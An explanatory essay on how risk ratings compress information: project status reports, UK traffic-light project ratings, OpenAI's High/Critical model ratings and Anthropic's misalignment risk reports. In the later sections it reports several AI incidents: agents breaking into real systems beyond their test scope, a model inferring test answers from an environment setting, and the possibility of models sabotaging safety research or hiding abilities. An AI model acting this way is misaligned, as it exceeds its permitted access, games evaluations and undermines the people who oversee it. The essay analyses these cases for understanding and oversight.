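Status reports seem to be most biased on the projects where accuracy matters most. Anandasivam and Premm (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. The respondents were more likely to slant their reports when a project was large, important or poorly controlled.

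The report then has to pass through several layers of management. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, uses the term "green shifting" for the tendency of written reports to get greener as they pass through more political filters. The magazine was relaying practitioners' experience, not measurements, but even small distortions add up quickly. If each of three managers passes on a red status unchanged 80% of the time, it reaches the top as red only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

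Executives who suspect this have sent in auditors, sometimes with poor results. In *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil and the same colleagues describe projects in which the teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and useless, and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive. This happened in only some of the projects, so it isn't an argument against auditing in general. Executives who don't take warnings seriously can also create a "climate of silence" in which employees grow even more reluctant to report bad news, according to one of the researchers, Charalambos Iacovou, quoted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2014).

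Treating every green report as amber doesn't work well either. If the survey figures are right, more than half of all reports are unbiased or already too pessimistic, and a uniform correction would make those less accurate.

### Majority color and worst color

Suppose a hospital is replacing its patient records system. The project has seven parts, and all seven team leaders report honestly:

| Part of the project | Status |
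|---|---|
| Software | Green |
| Computers and network | Green |
| Staff training | Green |
| Help desk | Green |
| Supplier contracts | Green |
| New clinic timetables | Amber |
| Moving the old patient records | Red |

The project is green if it takes the color of most of its parts, and red if it takes the worst color. Red is the better answer here, because the hospital can't use the new system without its patients' records. If the only red item were a staff newsletter about the project, green would be better. A sensible rule therefore has to account for which parts the project can't do without.

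Rating a project by the majority color of its parts becomes more misleading with each layer of management. Suppose a program has three projects with three parts each. Two of the projects have two green parts and one red part, so both are rated green. The third project's parts are all red. The program is still rated green because two of its three projects are green, although five of its nine parts are red. With one more layer rated the same way, the top color can be green when 19 of 27 parts are red.

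The worst-color rule has the opposite problem of turning programs red too often. If a program has 20 parts and each has an independent 10% chance of being red, at least one is red 88% of the time. Executives would soon learn to ignore a program that is nearly always red. The rule also puts pressure on team leaders to soften their reports, since any one of them can turn the whole program red.

Neither rule flags a troubled project whose parts are all green. Suppose each of the hospital's seven parts has a 90% chance of being ready on time, which most people would call green. If the hospital needs all seven and delays in one don't affect the others, the chance that everything is ready on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The actual chance would probably be higher, because delays often share a cause and tend to happen together, but the hospital can't calculate it from the seven green ratings alone.

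### Universal Credit

Universal Credit is a British welfare reform that combines six benefits into one. During planning, those benefits cost £67 billion a year. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to start taking new claims nationwide in October 2013 and to finish moving existing claimants onto it in 2017.

The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013) describes a troubled program in which the department kept the program team separate and let it work largely on its own. In mid-2012, a supplier-led review and the Major Projects Authority, the government's internal reviewer of large projects, both found a "fortress" mentality in the team. The supplier-led review also found a culture of "good news" reporting that limited open discussion of risks.

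The program's board could not easily check the good news. It knew how much activity there was on the computer systems, but not what that activity had achieved for the money spent. It therefore relied on outside reviews, which were too infrequent to replace regular information. Fifty different people attended the board as core members during 2012.

The outside reviewers did warn of problems. The team had no detailed plan of how the finished service would work, a concern the Major Projects Authority called "high" in November 2011, "critical" in May 2012 and "urgent" in February 2013. All five of its main concerns in February 2013 had come up in earlier reviews. Of the recommendations the department received in 2012, it had not fully carried out 67% by January 2013.

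The minister in charge, Iain Duncan Smith, accepted part of this criticism. He told the House of Commons that he had ordered an independent review in early 2012, which found that "a culture of good news was prevailing", and had replaced the program's leaders that October (Parallel Parliament, 2013). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher in *Committee publishes report on the early progress of Universal Credit* (2013), concluding that the department had reported only good news and denied problems, and that senior managers had learned of the trouble only through ad hoc reviews. The department had spent £425 million by April 2013, and the committee expected it to write off at least £140 million of computer systems.

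The misleading good news was mainly inside the department, because the Authority's rating was not green. According to Computer Weekly's *Universal Credit*, which draws on internal reviews that the government kept confidential until 2018, the Authority rated the program red in February 2013. But the first ratings it published, in May 2013, described projects as of September 2012, so the public saw the milder amber/red. In July 2013, the official running the program told a parliamentary committee that "all is well".

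### A rating of "reset"

In May 2014 the Major Projects Authority published its second set of ratings. New Statesman (2014) reported that Universal Credit's rating had changed from amber/red to "reset", a category no major project had received before. According to a footnote in the Authority's annual report for 2013–14, officials had developed a plan to put the program on a more secure footing, and the rating reflected this new status.

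Margaret Hodge, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, objected that the new category created secrecy. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), the Authority's chief executive, John Manzoni, defended it as an accurate description of September 2013, when the program was being fundamentally reshaped. He also said that ministers ultimately decided on the label, and that it had probably helped by giving the team "a bit of breathing space". The Independent's *Letter from the Whitehall Editor*, a comment piece, says that Duncan Smith had protested against an ordinary rating.

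The Authority's definition of red already covered such a project, since it included projects that "may need re-scoping". There is a reasonable case for leaving the project unrated, because the colors express confidence that a project will meet its plan, which means little while officials are writing a new one. But the need for breathing space is also a reason to soften any bad rating, and by the time the report came out, reviewers had given the program an ordinary rating again. Computer Weekly reports that the internal review of March 2014 rated it amber/red, but Manzoni, citing the government's transparency policy, declined to tell the committee its current color that June. The next annual report rated it amber/red as of September 2014, according to Public Sector Executive's *Universal Credit and HS2 delivery in doubt*.

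The program recovered slowly. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014) gave December 2019 as the new date for moving 93% of claimants. The project that handled the later stages left the government's list of major projects in 2025–26 after meeting its objectives.

### From five levels to three

The UK still publishes these ratings every year as delivery confidence assessments. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) now produces them. The official responsible for each project rates it every quarter, but NISTA substitutes its own rating if it has supported or independently reviewed the project in the past six months. The published totals therefore mix self-assessments with outside judgments.

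The original scale had five levels, and the current one has three:

| Rating | Chance of successful delivery, in the 2014 definitions | Projects in September 2013 | Projects in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Highly likely | 17 | 29 |
| Amber/green | Probable | 54 | (no longer used) |
| Amber | Feasible, with significant problems | 63 | 109 |
| Amber/red | In doubt | 37 | (no longer used) |
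| Red | Appears unachievable | 4 | 34 |
| No color | | 24 | 17 |

The change removed amber/red, the rating that Universal Credit had in 2012 and 2014. An official who thinks delivery is "in doubt" must now choose between amber, which means delivery appears feasible, and red. Some projects that would once have been amber/red are probably red today, so the rise from 4 reds to 34 doesn't show that projects have become worse. A better comparison is with the previous year, for which Civil Service World reported 14% green, 63% amber and 15% red. In March 2026 the shares were 15%, 58% and 18%. NISTA attributes the larger share of red to changes in which projects are on the list.

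Because so many projects are rated amber, the overall picture depends on whether a reader groups amber with green or with red. Infrastructure Intelligence's *NISTA gives Major Project Portfolio update* (2026) grouped it with green and reported that delivery was likely or feasible for most projects. BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track*, which looked at one category of project, grouped it with red. Both groupings fit the definition of amber, which covers projects that appear feasible but need management attention.

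Red is also ambiguous. BCIS says it means that delivery "appears to be unachievable", while NISTA stresses that a red rating does not mean a project will fail. Both can be true if red means that the project can't succeed as things stand but might if the plan changes. A reader who sees only the color could easily take it for a forecast of failure.

### Have the ratings predicted outcomes?

The published figures are not enough to tell whether early ratings predict how projects turn out. A good test would compare every project's early rating with its final cost, finishing date and benefits, but the annual reports mostly show how ratings change from one year to the next. The National Audit Office's review of the first annual report, *Major Projects Authority Annual Report 2012-13 and government project assurance* (2014), found that important data were missing or unavailable for 25% of projects.

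The latest report comes closer, because it covers the 42 projects that left the list during the year. Of these, 26 reported delivering their objectives, seven closed early, eight no longer met the criteria for inclusion, and one was replaced by another project. Seventeen were rated green, 21 amber and three red, and one was exempt and had no published rating. NISTA doesn't say which ratings went with which outcomes, but at least three of the seven that closed early must have been green or amber, because only four of the 42 were red or exempt. Those ratings may still have been right, because a government can cancel a healthy project after a change of policy.

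Even complete data would be hard to interpret, because a red rating brings help. If the help works, the project succeeds and the warning looks like a false alarm. A fair test would have to record what officials did after each rating, and ideally compare similar projects that did and didn't get help.

NISTA also has a new AI tool, the Early Warning System, that flags projects at risk of turning red. NISTA says the tool has already proved helpful but gives no accuracy figures. Predicting a project's color next quarter is easier to check than predicting whether the project will succeed, but a tool could predict colors well even if the colors themselves were poor forecasts of success.

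### The case for traffic lights

The best argument for traffic lights is that attention is scarce. The March 2026 list had 189 projects with a total lifetime cost of £924 billion, and no minister could follow them all closely. Picking out 34 for urgent attention is useful even if readers learn little from the ratings about the other 155. NISTA says a red rating triggers deeper support and quick help from experts. A red rating can also start a conversation that a long report would not, since an executive who sees it will probably ask why.

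The Major Projects Authority offered some evidence that this works. Of the 31 projects it rated red or amber/red in September 2012, more than half had improved a year later and only one had got worse. Among all 122 projects with published ratings in both years, 35 improved and 25 declined.

The improvement among the worst-rated projects is encouraging, but some of it would have happened anyway. A red project can't get a lower rating, and an amber/red project can fall only one level, so changes at the bottom of the scale are mostly upward. Projects also tend to get better ratings as they move from early planning toward completion. The Authority was judging projects it had advised, and it had no comparison group of troubled projects without ratings.

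Universal Credit is better evidence that a harsh assessment can force people to discuss a project's problems. After the review of February 2013, the head of the Major Projects Authority took over the program for 13 weeks, suspended its board and began a new plan. This response can't be credited to the color alone, because the review also explained what was missing and recommended that further work stop until the department had rethought its approach. Earlier reviews had raised the same concerns, and the department had carried on.

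## What lies beneath a "High" or "Critical" rating of an AI model?

OpenAI rates its most capable AI models to decide what safeguards they need, much as British officials rate a project red partly to get it help. The company first published its rules for this, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. Version 2 (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

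### From four levels to two

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a scorecard with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "Low" and "Medium" ratings from its Preparedness Framework, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It could release a model with either rating, so the distinction between them didn't affect any decision. Accounts that still list four levels describe the earlier version.

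The two remaining levels, High and Critical, are capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards. A model is rated High if its abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It is rated Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

The revision also changed what the ratings measure. Under the 2023 rules, good safeguards could lower a model's score from high to medium. Now the rating covers only what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. Safeguards therefore no longer lower a model's rating, but OpenAI can release a High model once it considers them sufficient. Someone who remembered the 2023 rules might think that such a release violated them.

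These two thresholds still applied in autumn 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. In that breach, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while taking a hacking test. But the documents OpenAI published in September for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, still use High and Critical and define Critical hacking ability as the 2025 text does.

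### What the ratings trigger

The same word triggers different safeguards in different categories:

| Category | A model is High if it... | What High requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
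| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

The rule for a Critical rating is stricter and is the same in all three categories. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

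GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

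The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and tighten its security. But OpenAI decides when the safeguards meet a Critical standard, so the halt can be long, short or partial. Someone who knew only the word "Critical" and the written rule would probably not have expected a public release within a month of the first warning.

### Four tests behind "High" in biology

When AI developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

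OpenAI can't safely test whether a novice could make a biological weapon with Astra's help. It assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Four tests measure how much Astra knows about this kind of work. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

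Astra refused to answer some questions because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous work. The card therefore gives a second score that counts every refusal as a success:

| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
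| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra is above the threshold on three tests and below it on one. The framework has no rule for how many tests a model must pass, and the Safety Advisory Group is meant to judge all the evidence together.

Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting the refusals as failures gives 63%, and counting them as successes gives 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own tests of Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86%.

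To reach the 80% threshold, Astra would have to correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused. That seems likely given how well it did on the others, although the refused questions may have been harder. OpenAI could find out by giving the test to a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. The framework calls for such versions in its capability tests, and OpenAI used one in some of its biology tests for Critical ability. For the four High tests, the card gives the adjusted scores instead.

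OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because they may be saturated. A saturated test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, but it can still show that a model has overtaken human experts, so these results count as evidence. Without the two tests, though, Astra would have passed one test and failed one.

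The thresholds also have weaknesses. The TroubleshootingBench threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends heavily on roughly the third-best expert's score. Astra scored far enough above it that a somewhat better group of experts would probably not have changed the result. The margin is even wider on the virology test, where 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, less than half of Astra's score.

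A more serious limitation is that all four tests compare the model with experts at answering questions, while the definition of High is about novices creating threats. A model might answer questions better than most virologists and still be unable to teach a beginner to do the work. An uplift study, in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, would test this more directly. OpenAI has used such studies before, and the card acknowledges that more of them could change its conclusion about Astra.

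The rating also covers more than the tests do. It applies to biological and chemical abilities together, but OpenAI uses the biology tests as indicators for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it gives readers little evidence about chemical weapons.

### Shown to be High, or treated as High?

The detailed part of the card concludes that OpenAI should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but does not claim to have shown that the model is High. The summary at the start of the same chapter drops this qualification and puts Astra at the High level, so its readers would think OpenAI was surer than it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, gives the Critical rating for cybersecurity but leaves out the biology rating. The omission is understandable in a list of what was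 new about the launch, since the card recommends only keeping the existing High safeguards for biology.

A precautionary rating makes sense when a missed danger would cost much more than an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose the safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the model really is High. If p is the probability that it is, adding the safeguards is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

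If the possible loss were, hypothetically, 50 times the cost of the safeguards, OpenAI should add them whenever the probability that a model has High capability is above 2%. Two models could therefore both be rated High when one almost certainly has that capability and the other probably doesn't. The difference doesn't matter to the engineers who build the safeguards, because both models need them, but it matters a great deal to a health official who wants to know how much AI has increased the risk of bioterrorism.

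The cybersecurity rating went through both stages in less than a month. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical and began strengthening safeguards without waiting for proof. By September 1, it had run more tests and believed that Astra met the threshold. A label such as "Critical (not ruled out)" would easily have distinguished the first stage from the second. "High (precautionary)" would make the same distinction for biology.

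### How far below the line?

OpenAI also tested whether Astra was Critical in biology, which would mean that it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of the four current tests, which measure how well it predicts the results of biological experiments:

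| What the model predicts | Astra | Version trained not to refuse | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus used as a gene carrier | 0.528 | (no separate score) | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

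The card says that setting a threshold is difficult for the last three tests and describes the threshold for the first as preliminary. For the last three, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also used a statistical baseline for the last test.

The uncertainty matters most for the first test. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.50 instead of 0.60, Astra would have passed, and so would the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. On the next two tests, the threshold would have to fall by a third or more for Astra to pass. "Not Critical" is therefore a fairly safe conclusion from the results together, though the tests are only indirect measures of the ability to design a dangerous pathogen.

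One of the tests OpenAI is retiring shows how a score can mislead. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one did. Some earlier versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a setting on the test computer. A model that knew there was one right answer and picked at random would be right 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the old 30% threshold. The released model scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

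Dropping the names "low" and "medium" also hides differences between models below High. In self-improvement, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI places this result below its indicative threshold for High, so the framework has no label to distinguish Astra from a model that fixed none.

SecureBio's results show that a model can also get better at some tasks and worse at others while its rating stays the same. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test (57.8%). It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on a third test (61.6% against 67.6%). It was better at independently reproducing biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of their published performance against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

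### How much can one cybersecurity rating cover?

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High, so the rating covered several months of progress. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch in that period, but the rating stayed the same. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra got the same rating in November.

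The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has compared three of these models on one task. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for each model, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the run counts, times and costs:

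| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

The change in rating from High to Critical reflects a real difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while both Astra models always did.

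The Critical rating shared by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less per typical success. That difference could matter to a bank deciding how quickly it must repair its systems, even if both models require the same kinds of safeguards.

These results don't estimate what an ordinary user could do, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack. But the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute success rate, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

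The system card shows a similar gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In a test with 22 targets based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Sol succeeded on one and Astra on ten. On a reverse-engineering test, which requires working out how a finished program operates, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also scored 100% on a test that uses known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects this score is too high because Astra had memorized some old flaws in training. On newer flaws that Astra could not have seen, it still did much better than Sol.

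### Which kind of "Critical"?

A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also gets the rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The rating doesn't show which condition a model met, or whether it met both.

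The card's most direct evidence for the first condition is a test in which OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

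The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets of challenges. On the set that used real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" group, and according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

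Irregular's challenges also have ratings, and these turned out to be a poor guide to what the models found difficult:

| Irregular's difficulty rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that people consider hard may need a skill that the models have, or the groups may contain very different tasks.

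The results from OpenAI and Irregular are hard to compare because their targets and conditions differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Two successes against widely used products are impressive, but the first condition requires success against "many" well-protected systems. On that evidence alone, a cautious reader could have called Astra "probably Critical". The British result from December strengthens the case, mainly for the second condition, and the institute said it supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

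### Meta's "high" and "critical"

OpenAI's rating describes a model's ability, which is only part of the risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra is more capable at hacking but also harder to misuse. Comparing the two models' risk requires both facts, but the ratings "Critical" and "High" reflect only ability.

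Meta used similar words for something closer to the risk that remains after safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, rates risk as moderate, high or critical. The risk is critical if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. Meta then stops development. The risk is high if the model would help significantly with such an attack but would not be enough to enable it. Meta doesn't release a model at that level until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

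The same model could therefore get different ratings under the two systems. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but had excellent safeguards would be High for OpenAI and might be moderate for Meta. The systems differ even more on "Critical". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with that rating, but Meta would never release a model it still considered critical.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which abilities to track. But a table that listed both companies' models as "high" or "critical" would mix ratings of ability with ratings of remaining risk. Anthropic's risk levels would not fit in the same column either, because they are estimates of the risk itself.

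### The case for a simple trigger

OpenAI could reply that it never meant the rating to measure a model precisely. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the 2025 revision, presents High and Critical as two clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. If a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, arguing over how far it is above the threshold could delay them.

The people who act on the rating also see much more than the rating itself. The Safety Advisory Group receives a report with the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. Much of this is also public. The system card gives the scores, thresholds and refusal adjustments, and in it OpenAI acknowledges that some tests may be saturated and that some thresholds are hard to set. Nearly all the above criticisms of the biology rating rely on facts that OpenAI chose to publish.

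This is a good defense of using the rating inside OpenAI and a fair reason not to replace it with a ten-level scale. Finer levels in biology would add little when OpenAI is unsure whether Astra is above even the first one. The defense is weaker for people outside the company who see only the rating in a headline or summary. They may need to know whether the rating is a precaution, which tests support it, and how the model compares with the previous one. OpenAI could add this in two or three sentences.

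The rating also cannot show further increases in risk once a model reaches Critical, the top of the scale. Critical has no upper limit, like the "over 1,000 deaths" band on a risk matrix, so the next large improvement in hacking ability will not change the rating, even if it makes the model much more dangerous. OpenAI can still demand better safeguards for each new model, because its framework requires a fresh assessment when the existing one no longer fits.

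## What does it mean to call an AI risk "very low"?

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings describe what a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rates the danger that remains after its safeguards. It does this in risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, but its conclusion about each risk is only a few words.

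The early reports dealt with sabotage. Anthropic uses the term for a model exploiting its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research. Later reports refer to misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts against its developer's intentions or basic ethics.

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
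|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The phrase "very low" comes from a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 described the risk in almost the same words. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview, which was much more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic judged that the risk had grown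 but still called it "very low", so anyone who followed only that rating would have seen no change until August.

The two ratings also don't cover quite the same risk. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, but the April assessment left them out.

### Is there a number behind the words?

None of the summaries gives a probability for "very low". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the phrase meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, a definition that leaves "significant" undefined.

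The reports do give a number for severity. In a footnote to the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose the sabotage would raise that likelihood from 2% to 3%. If "very low" means a 1 in 100 chance of such sabotage, the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. If it means 1 in 100,000, the model adds 1 in 10 million. Both readings fit the words, and the research on probability phrases suggests that readers will choose differently.

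A probability would also need a time period, like the two or five years in the UK's risk register, and the summaries don't give one. It would need a baseline too. Anthropic distinguishes the risk that its own systems add from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The February summary table has only one rating per threat and doesn't show which of these risks it describes.

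Even the order of the words is unclear. That table rates automated research "very low", sabotage "very low but not negligible", and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below it, Anthropic describes the risks as "low" for every threat, so "low" there includes "very low". Six months later, the difference between "low" and "very low" made headlines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, concludes that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Mowshowitz leans toward "medium" for misalignment, but without definitions it is hard to tell whether he thinks the risk is larger than Anthropic does or just uses the words differently.

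The lack of numbers also makes it hard to check how Anthropic combines its judgments. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rests on eight claims. For each kind of misalignment, the reasoning follows a formula:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to deal with the harm from such a model. Suppose "very unlikely" means 10%, the top of the range that the UN's climate panel gives that phrase, and safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of the harm such a model would do without safeguards. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the figure is 0.04%. Few people would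 call a 4% chance of catastrophe "very low", but Anthropic's wording is consistent with it.

The judgment of "very unlikely" itself combines four weaker ones. Anthropic thinks that each of four lines of evidence makes this kind of misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose those phrases mean 20% and 30%, and that someone who had seen no evidence would start from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

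0.25 × 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.25 ≈ 0.011,

which is a probability of about 1%. If all four really depend on the same observation, the probability stays near 20%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if its models were better at hiding their abilities than it believes.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Two weeks before the August report, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off, and that a mistake in the test setup gave them internet access.

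The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as its reason for raising the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating, but that it chose "low" because it was less certain.

This may sound like caution for its own sake, but doubt about an argument does make the expected risk larger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if the argument has a serious flaw. If d is the probability of a flaw, the overall chance is

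(1 − d) × 0.01% + d × 5%.

With a 1% chance of a flaw, this comes to 0.06%. With a 10% chance, it comes to 0.5%, more than eight times as much, although the argument itself still gives 0.01%. An incident that the company didn't expect is a good reason to increase d, so Anthropic was right to let it affect the rating. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic published no such calculation.)

Someone who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure of its reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented the change as a rise in risk, which is a fair reading of the label but doesn't convey that Anthropic thought its original case probably still held.

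Mowshowitz also argues that the total risk can't be "very low" if it includes misalignment that somebody plants in a model on purpose, because Anthropic rates that risk alone as "low". Anthropic could answer that the total excludes planted misalignment, because its main analysis covers only misalignment that arises by accident. The overall rating would then cover less than its title suggests.

The single-word rating also doesn't show that people at Anthropic disagreed about it. The company had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to the review, senior people argued on both sides before the company raised the rating. Anthropic's staff evidently knew that they disagreed, unlike Sherman Kent's colleagues, who didn't realize they understood "serious possibility" differently.

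In August Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It had found that its filters against requests for help with biological weapons had not been running for contractors who give feedback on its models. Over eleven months, about 50,000 people had used the models without these filters, in 133 million exchanges.

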